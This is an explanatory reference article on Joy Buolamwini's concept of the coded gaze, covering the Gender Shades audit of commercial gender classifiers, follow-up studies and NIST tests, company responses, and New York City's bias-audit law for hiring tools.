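# Joy Buolamwini's idea of the coded gaze

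## Where the coded gaze came from and what it claims, 2015 to 2017

The coded gaze is Joy Buolamwini's term for the priorities, preferences and prejudices of the people who shape a technology, as reflected in what the technology does. Buolamwini is a Canadian-American computer scientist who also calls herself a "poet of code". She studied at the Georgia Institute of Technology and at Oxford before joining the MIT Media Lab, where the idea grew out of an art project in 2015. She named it in 2016. Her best-known work, Gender Shades, tested commercial software that labels faces female or male and found the highest error rates on darker-skinned women. The idea came before the test and includes claims well beyond what the test could measure.

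### The mirror and the mask

The art project, the Aspire Mirror, laid a digital image over the viewer's reflection, such as a lion's face for someone who wanted to feel powerful in the morning. To place the image, the program had to find the viewer's face through a webcam, and it had great trouble finding Buolamwini's. When she put on a white mask, it detected her. Buolamwini dates the episode to 2015 in *Artificial intelligence has a problem with gender and racial bias*. In a video for the Ford Foundation, *Fighting the "coded gaze"*, she called detection with the mask "flawless" and said that this was when she decided to find out why.

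In her 2016 TED talk, Buolamwini described meeting the problem earlier, when an undergraduate assignment required her to make a robot play peek-a-boo. The robot couldn't detect her face, so she used her roommate's to finish the work and assumed somebody else would solve the problem. Not long afterwards, she toured start-ups in Hong Kong, where one company demonstrated a social robot that responded to everyone in the group except her. Its developers were using the same off-the-shelf software that she had used.

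These incidents are thin evidence about software in general. They involve only one woman's face and, in the mirror's case, a webcam that she herself calls cheap. A white mask also differs from a dark face in more than colour. The Hong Kong story is more interesting because the same failure occurred with a different robot in a different country. It also shows that this can happen without much deliberate choice, since the developers there had presumably never thought about dark skin and had downloaded a package that already had these weaknesses.

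Buolamwini first used the phrase in a May 2016 Medium article calling for an "Inclusive Code" movement, according to her master's thesis, *Gender Shades* (2017). The movement became the Algorithmic Justice League, which she founded that year. In her acknowledgements, she credits a bookshop talk by Cathy O'Neil, the data scientist who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, with giving her the final nudge. A short film about the coded gaze opened at the Museum of Fine Arts in Boston, and by August 2017 her TED talk had passed 750,000 views. The League set out to publicise bias in AI, build tools for researchers to check their datasets, and supply better benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled examples that developers use to score their systems.

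### What the software does with a face

In the talk, Buolamwini used "facial recognition" loosely, as most people do, but in her thesis she distinguished three tasks. Face detection determines whether an image contains a face, and where. Face classification puts a face in a category, such as an age band, an expression or a gender. Face recognition ties a face to a particular person, either by comparing two images (verification, as when a phone unlocks for its owner) or by searching a gallery for a match (identification, as when a police officer runs a photograph against a database of wanted people).

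The Aspire Mirror failed at face detection, Gender Shades tested gender classification, and much of the worry about police use concerns identification. A bad result on one task doesn't prove a bad result on another, but detection comes first, so a face that the detector misses never reaches the later steps. Even supplying a photograph can go wrong. Buolamwini cites an automated passport system in New Zealand that rejected a picture of a man of Asian descent because the software classed his open eyes as closed.

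Programmers train a face detector on images in which someone has marked the faces. A learning algorithm adjusts the program until its answers match the marks. One influential detector, which Viola and Jones published in 2001, uses simple rectangular patterns of light and dark. Training selects the patterns that best distinguish faces from background, and the finished program discards unpromising regions of the picture in stages to concentrate its computation on the rest. If the training images include few dark faces, the selected patterns may fit dark faces badly, and the program may discard such faces as background. Buolamwini explained her own case in roughly this way in the TED talk, saying that a face that strays too far from "the established norm" of the training set is harder to detect. She did not test this explanation there.

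Errors of this kind can also pass from one system to the next. MegaFace, a public collection of a million face images, consists of images that an existing detector called Head Hunter picked out of a much larger set from Flickr. Any kind of face that Head Hunter tends to miss will be scarce in MegaFace, and Buolamwini expected later systems trained on the collection to have the same weakness.

### One phrase, several definitions

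In her TED talk, Buolamwini calls the coded gaze "my term for algorithmic bias". Her 2017 thesis describes it in two ways within a few lines of each other. It is first bias in AI "that can lead to exclusionary experiences or discriminatory practices", and then the view that any technology humans create "will reflect individual or collective values, priorities and if unchecked, prejudices".

In a June 2018 New York Times article, *When the Robot Doesn't See Dark Skin*, Buolamwini located the coded gaze in the "conscious and unconscious" priorities and prejudices of the people who design AI systems. The Algorithmic Justice League instead refers to the "priorities, preferences, and at times prejudices" of those with the power to shape the technology. Buolamwini's 2023 book, *Unmasking AI*, uses nearly the same wording as the League, and Nguyen quotes it in a review. Her 2022 doctoral thesis,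 *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits*, uses the term for the ways in which "discrimination and other harms" get into algorithmic systems.

These wordings define the coded gaze differently. In the TED talk it is a fault in the output. In the Times article it is a cause of that fault, found in the designers' own thinking. In the 2022 wording it is the way harm gets in, and the designers are not mentioned. The choice of definition affects what counts as evidence. If the coded gaze is bias in what a system does, an audit that finds a gap between groups is enough to show it. If it is the makers' priorities, the same gap is only partial evidence, because someone still has to show that those priorities produced it.

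The League's version also covers more people than the designers who write code. The people with power over a technology include the executive who sets the deadline, the customer who orders the system and the agency that pays for the benchmark, some of whom will never read the code. This is the most defensible of the definitions, because many of a system's problems arise before anyone starts programming.

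In *If you have a face you have a place in the conversation*, an NPR interview about her book, Buolamwini called the coded gaze a "cousin concept" of the male gaze and the white gaze. The male gaze is film critics' name for showing women as a male viewer would like to see them. *Unmasking the bias in facial recognition algorithms*, an excerpt from the book, describes the white gaze as setting the standard for "who is worthy of attention" and for what counts as beautiful. A director can film with the male gaze without disliking women, by framing shots the way directors usually do. A programmer can similarly produce the coded gaze without ill will, by testing a webcam on whoever happens to be in the office.

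### Three claims

The phrase bundles together three claims that need different evidence:

1. The choices of a system's makers shape what the system does.
2. When the system fails, it tends to fail people who were absent from the making.
3. None of this requires ill will.

The claim that a system can discriminate without ill will is the easiest to defend, partly because Buolamwini builds it into how she defines her terms. "Intent is not essential for a system to discriminate," she wrote in the 2017 thesis; it is enough that the results differ between social groups. The Gender Shades project's own description, which appears on the Wichita State University Libraries page *The Gender Shades Project*, uses the phrase "inadvertent negligence".

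A US government face benchmark called IJB-A was designed for wide geographic diversity, but about four-fifths of the people in it had lighter skin. In the book excerpt, Buolamwini traces this to the researchers' reasonable decision to pick public figures, often politicians, to get round privacy problems. But men held 76.7% of seats in the world's parliaments at the time, and politicians who get more press coverage have more usable pictures online, which again favours the lighter-skinned. She calls such inherited skews "power shadows", and they can arise without anyone intending them.

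The claim about absent people is less clear, because a group can be missing from the team that builds a system or from the data the team uses. Buolamwini tends not to separate the two, as in the Ford video, where she describes technology that a homogeneous group both develops and benefits from. In the TED talk, "who codes matters" is the first of her three principles, ahead of how and why, and she asks for teams whose members can "check each other's blind spots". But either absence can occur without the other, since a diverse team can train on a skewed dataset and a team of white men can collect a good one.

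Makers' choices enter at many points. A camera's exposure settings affect how much detail survives in a dark face. The training data determine what the program treats as a normal face, and the benchmark determines which failures its makers notice. If four-fifths of the test faces are light-skinned, a system can do badly on the others and still get a respectable overall score. Software that sorts faces into female and male has no category for anyone who is neither, a choice its makers made before collecting any pictures. Someone also sets the threshold, the score above which the program reports a face or a match. Raising it makes the program miss more real faces, while lowering it makes the program mistake more things, such as patches of wallpaper, for faces.

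People also decide whether to build and use a system at all. Buolamwini mentions Faception, an Israeli start-up that offered to identify terrorists, paedophiles and poker players by their facial features. Better training data would hardly make that product acceptable. In the book excerpt, she describes how Amazon trained a model to screen résumés on the records of past successful employees, and found that it was filtering out résumés that contained the word "women". When the engineers could not remove the bias, the company did not adopt the system.

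### Makers or data?

Testing whether it matters who makes the choices is hard, because in ordinary life the programmers, the data and the company all vary together. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*, separated some of these factors with a randomised experiment. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers to predict how well 20,000 people had done on a maths test, using the sort of biographical facts found on a job application. Most of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, where the task counted as graded homework, and 60 were freelancers.

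The control group got training data with realistic gaps. A short summary of *Biased Programmers?* calls this a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths. Another group got representative data. The remaining engineers got the flawed data along with either a reminder that algorithms can be biased, or that reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for the gaps. The researchers then checked 8.2 million predictions against real test scores, and ran the programs on pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

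Cowgill and colleagues found that biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. About a third of the benefit of better data came about because engineers who had it worked longer and responded more strongly to incentives. The study found no evidence that women, minority engineers or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. The reminder improved accuracy, though mainly by making predictions less erratic. The technical paper helped the engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice.

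This finding counts against "who codes matters" if the phrase means that programmers from under-represented groups will individually write fairer programs. It gives more support to the point about blind spots, because programmers' errors tended to resemble those of others in their own demographic group, especially among men. Averaging two men's predictions preserved their shared mistakes, while averaging a man's with a woman's improved the result. The null finding also deserves some caution because Black and Latino engineers made up only about 5% of the sample, or some 20 people.

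The experiment clears the makers only if choosing the data is not part of making the system. Here the researchers chose the data and handed it over. In a company someone else would do this, and the League's definition covers that person. The study therefore counts against the idea that the coded gaze comes from the individual coder's mind, but supports the idea that it comes from decisions about what data to collect.

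Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, have many more decisions to make. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models from American, Chinese, Russian, European and Middle Eastern developers to describe 3,991 political figures. Each model did this in as many of the UN's six official languages as it supported. The prompts asked for a plain description and did not reveal the purpose. In a fresh conversation, the researchers then showed each model its own description and asked it to rate the writer's apparent opinion of the person, from very negative to very positive.

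The same model gave different assessments in different languages, which points towards the data, since the maker was the same. The maker's region also made a difference. American models prompted in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because that comparison changes both language and maker, comparing only American models in English is cleaner. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok to figures who stood for national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were close to Grok and Meta's was close to Gemini, which is not the grouping one would expect from the companies' reputations.

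So something besides language differs between companies. It could be the texts they select or the training they do afterwards. Buyl and colleagues did not try to establish what it was, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. The study also did not survey any developers about their beliefs, so its evidence is weaker than its title suggests. The closest thing to a direct link is Teuken, a German model whose developers set out to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. When prompted in French and Spanish, it was an outlier at the progressive end of the scale. The study tested models from 2024, and their successors may line up differently.

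Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked a similar question about image generators. He prompted Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for photorealistic pictures of "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", 400 times per phrase with each model, for a total of 3,200 images. An automatic classifier labelled 96.4% of the people white. It labelled 38 people Black in GPT's 1,600 images and none in Gemini's. Gemini produced mostly women (93.7%), while GPT produced mostly men (70.6%). GPT's results also varied with the wording, from 99.2% men for "a human being" to 72.5% women for "someone".

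Those labels came from face classification software, and Buolamwini became known for showing that such software makes more mistakes on some groups than on others. It therefore helps that Balestri measured skin tone separately, with a correction for lighting. About nine in ten of the people GPT generated had one of the two lightest skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step classification from dermatology. The people Gemini generated ranged more widely, though make-up may account for part of that, and hardly anyone from either model had one of the two darkest types.

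Balestri treats both systems as black boxes and declines to infer anyone's intentions, so the study shows that defaults differ between makers but not whether the makers' choices or their data caused the difference. The white default in both models looks like the effect of similar training pictures, but their opposite gender defaults are hard to explain that way. Balestri guesses that Google may have tuned its model to counter a male skew in the data and overcorrected, while OpenAI stayed closer to the data. If so, Google's priorities shaped the output without any prejudice against women, and it remains unclear why the company corrected for gender but not for skin colour.

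## The Gender Shades audit and its repeat, 2017 to 2019

Buolamwini had used a mirror that could find her face only behind a white mask, but that might have been one bad program failing on one person. Gender Shades tested for the problem more widely, with more than a thousand faces and three commercial products. Buolamwini ran the test in April and May 2017 and published the results in February 2018 with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research. Microsoft made one of the three products. The study was an algorithmic audit, in which outsiders feed a system chosen inputs and score its outputs without seeing how it works inside.

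### A benchmark made of parliamentarians

Buolamwini and Gebru first checked whether they could use an existing benchmark. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, the US government set, and 86.2% of Adience, a set that researchers use for gender classification. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. A program could misclassify all 22 and still be 95.6% accurate.

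For Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built their own benchmark, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures, and government websites post their photographs under permissive licences. The six countries rank high for the share of women in parliament, and their populations are towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Of the four subgroups by gender and skin type, darker-skinned women were the smallest, at 21.3% of the benchmark, and lighter-skinned men were the largest, at 30.3%.

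A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, because someone judging skin from a photograph can easily be off by one type. They then divided each group by gender, which gave four intersectional subgroups, meaning groups defined by two traits at once.

The Gender Shades audit tested Microsoft's Face API, IBM's Watson Visual Recognition, and Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii. Developers could pay to build any of them into their own applications. None of the companies gave accuracy figures on an existing gender benchmark in its documentation, and the terms of use for Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

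### What the software got wrong

The table gives the error rate for each subgroup, that is, the percentage of its faces that the software labelled with the wrong gender.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

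All three systems did worst on darker-skinned women, by a wide margin. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so an audit of men alone would have found no bias against darker-skinned people. IBM's software did poorly on darker-skinned men as well as darker-skinned women.

IBM's results show how an average can hide differences between groups. Its overall error rate was 12.1%, or about 154 wrong labels among 1,270 faces. The software mislabeled 34.7% of the benchmark's roughly 271 darker-skinned women, or about 94. They made up a fifth of the faces but accounted for 61% of the errors. Among about 385 lighter-skinned men, the software made one error.

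By this reference's own calculation, two columns in the paper's results table, "PPV" (positive predictive value) and "TPR" (true positive rate), appear to be swapped. For women, PPV should be the share of "female" labels that are correct, and TPR the share of women whom the software labels female. Suppose IBM's software labelled 79.7% of the 566 women correctly, which is 451, and labelled 5.6% of the 704 men female, which is 39. Then 451 of its 490 "female" labels were correct, or 92%, and the table lists 92.1% under "TPR". The swap doesn't affect the findings, because the error rates, which the paper defines as one minus PPV, match the share of each group that the software got wrong.

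### The South African check

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and to vary less in pose. Perhaps the software misclassified darker-skinned women more often because more of their photographs were poor.

To test this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone. Its parliament had the widest spread of skin types, and its 437 portraits were consistent in lighting and pose and comparable in resolution. They found the same pattern. Microsoft's software made no mistakes on lighter-skinned people or darker-skinned men, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of darker-skinned women, and IBM misclassified 33.1%.

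The subset includes only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so a program with a true error rate of 10% could, with some luck, classify all of them correctly. The roughly 192 darker-skinned men are better evidence. They were photographed for the same website, and none of the products got more than 5.7% of them wrong. If poor exposure of dark skin were the main problem, it should have raised the error rate for these men too.

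### Labels, skin and lipstick

Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged several weaknesses. They sorted people into women and men by name, title and appearance because the products offered only those two labels, and they called this a reductionist view of gender. The companies did not say whether their software was meant to detect gender identity or biological sex. Three of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale cover people whom others would see as white, which leaves only three for everyone else. The audit shows that error rates differ between broad groups, but it reveals little about differences within them.

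The audit's use of posed portraits is another weakness, because these are about the easiest pictures for a face program to classify. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs but did not test this. Later work with research models is consistent with their expectation. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) divided faces by lighting, image quality and accessories as well as by race and age. For some of these groups, accuracy at gender classification was as much as 26.43 percentage points below a model's overall accuracy. They tried several standard remedies, but none removed the gaps consistently.

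A more basic objection to the audit is that it sorted people by skin type, but the African and Nordic parliamentarians also differed in face shape, hairstyle and make-up. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, tried to separate these differences using a near-copy of the benchmark with 1,204 portraits. They found that light and dark skin in these pictures differed almost entirely in brightness rather than hue, so they could digitally lighten or darken a face without changing anything else. They then ran the altered pictures through Watson.

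Altering skin tone changed very few of Watson's gender labels. Lightening the skin of 212 darker-skinned women corrected five labels with a simple brightness shift and nine with a slower, more realistic method. Darkening the skin of 296 lighter-skinned women produced at most two new errors. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. That is fair for the group as a whole, but Watson had originally mislabelled only about 35 of the darker-skinned women, so the nine corrections fixed roughly a quarter of its mistakes in that group.

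The gap remained when the researchers cropped out the hair and trained new classifiers on faces alone, although hair length had seemed a more likely explanation. Watson had correctly labelled 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair but only 75% of those with short hair, and 29 of the 33 it mislabelled as men had short hair. The researchers then searched for the smallest parts of a picture that were enough to produce the label "female" in a classifier of their own. These were mostly lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up. The classifier had been trained on photographs of celebrities and seems to have learned what female celebrities look like.

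This is consistent with Gender Shades, in which Buolamwini and Gebru had already suggested that dark skin might go along with facial geometry or "gender display norms" that were rare in the training data. Muthukumar and colleagues reached much the same conclusion. They had hoped to build a classifier that ignored skin colour and so needed less varied data, but they ended up calling for training sets that vary by ethnicity, profession, culture and income. The error rates still stand, but the explanation for them shifts from skin colour to the narrow range of women in the training pictures.

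The companies did not disclose their training data, so neither study could examine it or trace the gap back to the makers' priorities. The audit shows that three companies were selling software with a large defect and that none of them had published a test that would have revealed it, but it doesn't show who knew about the defect.

### The repeat of August 2018

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, before publication. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and the other two took about six months. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who was at the University of Toronto, then repeated the test on the same benchmark in *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019). They added Amazon, which was promoting its Rekognition software to police, and Kairos, a small face recognition firm.

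The error gap, the difference in error rate between a product's worst-served and best-served subgroups, had shrunk for all three companies. IBM's fell from 34.4 to 16.7 percentage points, Microsoft's from 20.8 to 1.5, and Face++'s from 33.7 to 3.6. Overall accuracy also rose, so the companies had not narrowed their gaps by making their products worse for everyone else. IBM had responded fastest but closed the smallest share of its gap. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

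Raji and Buolamwini inferred that companies could close such gaps in a reasonable time once they made it a priority. The portraits had not changed, so better software could overcome whatever difficulty lay in photographing dark skin. This is good evidence that the gaps were avoidable, but weaker evidence that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their 2018 results can't show how much a company would have improved without being named.

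The scores also leave out faces that the software failed to detect, so a program that missed a darker-skinned woman's face, as the mirror had, would not score any lower for it.

Raji and Buolamwini also raised the risk of overfitting, which means tuning software so closely to one test that it does well there but not elsewhere. The 2018 paper contained everything a company needed to rebuild the benchmark. In *Two-Face*, Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021) later tested Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ on other sets of faces. On celebrity photographs from an earlier audit, accuracy at gender classification had fallen slightly. When they added visual noise to high-quality studio portraits, Face++ showed a 93% disparity in gender accuracy against Black women. Noise hurts most image software, so this doesn't prove overfitting, but it is a reason not to conclude from Microsoft's 1.5 points that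 the problem was solved.

### What a confidence threshold does

IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini got 16.97%. The difference comes largely from which answers each side counted. Watson returned a confidence score with every label. The auditors took whichever label had the higher score, while IBM counted only labels with at least 99% confidence.

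A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a program labels 100 women and gets 17 wrong. It is less than 99% sure about 42 of them, and 15 of the mistakes are in that group. Leaving out those 42 women lowers the error rate from 17% to 3.4%, or two mistakes on 58 faces, even though the software is the same and the 42 women get no answer.

Refusing to guess is sensible when a person can decide instead. But in the first audit Watson was least confident about darker-skinned women, so a high threshold would turn many of its errors on them into non-answers and hardly affect lighter-skinned men. IBM's own researchers found evidence that supports the auditors. Muthukumar and colleagues tested the August 2018 version of Watson on their near-copy of the benchmark, counted every label, and found an error rate of 17.5% on darker-skinned women. They also found that Watson made some mistakes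 with very high confidence scores, which a threshold would not necessarily catch.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon did not take its result quietly. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud division, called the paper misleading. He said that:

- facial analysis, which includes guessing gender, and facial recognition use different technology and different training data, so a test of one can't measure the other;
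- the auditors had not stated their confidence threshold, and police should use 99%;
- they had tested an old version, since Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018;
- Amazon's own test on more than 12,000 images, covering men and women of six ethnicities, found no significant difference in accuracy at gender classification.

He also reported a recognition test in which Amazon compared photographs from parliamentary websites with the million faces in MegaFace and found no false matches at the 99% threshold.

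The first objection draws a valid distinction, which Buolamwini had also drawn in her thesis. About 45 researchers answered it in an open letter, which also asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, as Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* reported. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. According to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019), they argued that "bias found in one system is cause for concern in the other". This is a reason to test the recognition software, but it doesn't establish what a test would find. Buolamwini also replied to the criticisms in *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing* (2019).

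The complaint about the old version is also reasonable, though in making it Amazon concedes that customers were using the tested version until November. Amazon's own results are harder to assess. Wood's post gives no accuracy figure for any group. The result of zero false matches in the recognition test depends on who is in MegaFace, because false matches mostly happen between people who look alike. If the detector used to collect MegaFace tended to miss darker faces, the dataset would have contained few look-alikes for a Senegalese parliamentarian.

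Amazon had already raised this problem in response to another test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how the American Civil Liberties Union used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 of them, disproportionately people of colour. Amazon replied that the mugshot gallery might have skewed the result, and that the testers had used a threshold of 80% instead of 99%. But 80% was Rekognition's default, so police would also use it unless they changed the setting.

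### NIST tests recognition itself

In December 2019 NIST, the US government's standards agency, published evidence that both sides had lacked. It had tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from visa, border and police records. It counted false positives, where the software matches photographs of two different people, and false negatives, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

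In one-to-one matching, most algorithms produced more false positives for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, often 10 to 100 times as many. Among American-made algorithms, the false positive rate was highest for American Indians. In searches of an FBI mugshot collection, the rate was higher for African American women, and an error of this kind can put an innocent person on a list of suspects.

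Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such dramatic difference between Asian and white faces. In these cases, where an algorithm was developed does correlate with whose faces it handles well, which is close to what the coded gaze predicts. NIST did not study causes, but Patrick Grother, who led the work, suggested that training data might explain the link. Gender Shades had included Face++ partly to look for a home advantage of this kind, but its benchmark was poorly suited to finding one because it included no Asian parliament.

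Buolamwini called the NIST study "a comprehensive rebuttal" of claims that the industry had overcome bias, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. The Security Industry Association, a trade body, read the study differently. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* pointed out that NIST tests anything a developer submits, including early work that is unlikely to reach customers, and that modern software is highly accurate. NIST's findings lend this some support. In searches, the algorithms that performed most evenly across demographic groups were also among the most accurate, so a buyer who chose well in 2019 could avoid much of the problem.

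More recent figures weaken that defence for one-to-one matching. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches about three pairs of strangers in 100,000 overall, then compares error rates across demographic groups. From the March 2025 results, the Federation of American Scientists calculates that the top-performing algorithm's false positive rate was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 (about one in 50) as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 (about one in 15,000). Across the ten best algorithms, the rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans, and the rate for women about 4.6 times the rate for men. False negative rates varied much less between groups.

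The factor of 358 compares the two most extreme groups, and as a ratio of two noisy estimates it is noisier than either. Cameras also differ between countries, and a visa photograph filed under the wrong name looks like a false match. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice his firm sees a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups. Klare has data that outsiders don't, but his company also sells face recognition software.

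*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), the slides for a talk in June, gives a narrower comparison that avoids the extremes. Among men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm wrongly matched about one pair in 24,000 when both men were born in Poland, and one in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana. If police searched for a man among 10,000 others from his own country, and the software compared him with each in turn, those rates would give an average of 0.4 false matches for the Pole and more than six for the Ghanaian. An agency can raise the threshold to reduce false matches for the Ghanaian, but the software will then miss more true matches for everybody.

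## From published error rates to withdrawals and bias-audit laws, 2018 to 2026

On 19 December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii with the companies' names removed. The names became public 52 days later, when The New York Times reported the results. Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference on 24 February 2018. The procedure closely follows one from computer security, in which researchers who find a flaw tell the maker privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish even if the flaw remains.

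Security researchers delay publishing a flaw mainly because the details tell attackers how to get in. An error rate doesn't help attackers, so the delay here mostly gave the companies time to check the result and prepare a reply. IBM used the time well, releasing its new version the day before the conference, and Buolamwini presented IBM's updated figures alongside her own. Microsoft and Megvii released their new versions in June, long after the findings had made the news.

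The 2018 repeat audit left open how much naming the companies had achieved. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), which Buolamwini co-authored, provides somewhat better evidence. It tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. The error gap in gender classification was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, both of which earlier audits had named, and 19.10 points for Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered.

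Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of more than 29 percentage points at guessing age, a task the earlier audits had not tested. Age is harder to guess, and 80 famous people are a small sample. Still, the gaps are what one would expect if companies fixed only what outsiders had tested.

### Congress and the cities

Buolamwini testified to two committees of the US House of Representatives in 2019. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), submitted to the science committee that June, went beyond face analysis and described two kinds of harm. One is unequal error, as when the leading pedestrian-detection programs miss children more often than adults. The other is "exclusion overhead", the extra time and effort people must put into using a system that was not designed for them.

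Her example of the second was Uber, which made drivers photograph themselves so that software could compare the picture with their profile. One transgender driver reported more than 100 checks in 18 months. An ordinary accuracy test would count each of these checks as a success if the driver eventually passed it.

Buolamwini also discussed HireVue, whose software rated job applicants' video interviews. The software was reportedly trained on an employer's current top performers, so if those people were mostly alike, it could learn to prefer similar applicants. She wanted outside testing of hiring tools, knowledgeable regulators, and consequences for companies that broke civil rights law.

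Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited Gender Shades in letters to three federal agencies. Raji and colleagues wrote that several legislative proposals and their accompanying memos treated audits such as Gender Shades as a possible condition for approving face software or for a moratorium on it. They objected to this use of their own work, arguing that passing such a test doesn't show that a product is safe to deploy.

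The link to the city bans is looser. San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using face recognition in May 2019, and Somerville and Oakland followed within months, helped by an American Civil Liberties Union campaign for local control of police surveillance. San Francisco's ordinance cites no study. Its stated reasons are that the technology would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's freedom from constant government monitoring. The first reason resembles the argument campaigners drew from Gender Shades, but the second would apply even if the software made no mistakes.

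### The withdrawals of June 2020

A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020. By 11 June, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had each announced limits on their face recognition business.

| Company | Promise in June 2020 | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop offering general-purpose face recognition and analysis software | In 2023 it won a British Home Office contract for a biometrics platform that includes face matching |
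| Amazon | To pause police use of Rekognition for one year | In 2021 it extended the pause until further notice. In 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed an FBI project using Rekognition, which Amazon said did not breach the pause |
| Microsoft | Not to sell face recognition to US police departments until a federal law governed it | In 2022 it began retiring the feature that guessed gender. In 2024 it barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition |

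The promises were narrower than the headlines suggested. IBM's covered "general purpose" software, which did not rule out custom systems, and Amazon's covered the police but not all government customers. IBM also gave up less than it seemed to, because, as Raji and colleagues noted, it had already removed face recognition from its public developer service in September 2019. Specialist suppliers such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI kept selling to police.

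The protests clearly determined when the companies withdrew. Gender Shades had been public for 28 months, Amazon had spent much of 2019 disputing the follow-up, and nothing about the software changed in the first week of June. But the companies kept selling police departments other products, including cloud storage. They gave up face recognition because people already associated it with racial bias. Gender Shades contributed much to that association, as did NIST's tests and years of pressure from civil rights groups, shareholders and employees. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, came close to acknowledging this in his letter to Congress, which called for bias testing of police AI, with the results audited and reported, but didn't mention the study.

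### How New York's bias-audit law works

Companies can drop voluntary promises at any time, but New York City made bias audits compulsory for hiring software. *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for a job or promotion and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

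The duty falls on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool, not on the company that built it, according to DCWP's guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An independent auditor must examine the tool within the year before its use. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice.

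The central calculation is the impact ratio, which DCWP's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) defines as a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. If 100 women and 100 men apply and the software passes 30 women and 50 men, the selection rates are 30% and 50%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6.

Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and warrants a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

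The law does require intersectional figures, which can reveal disparities that separate figures for race and sex miss. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the software passes 60 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. Women pass at 50% and men at 60%, a ratio of 0.83. The ratio of Black to white applicants' pass rates is also 0.83. Both ratios are above four-fifths, but the ratio of Black women's pass rate to that of any other group is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67.

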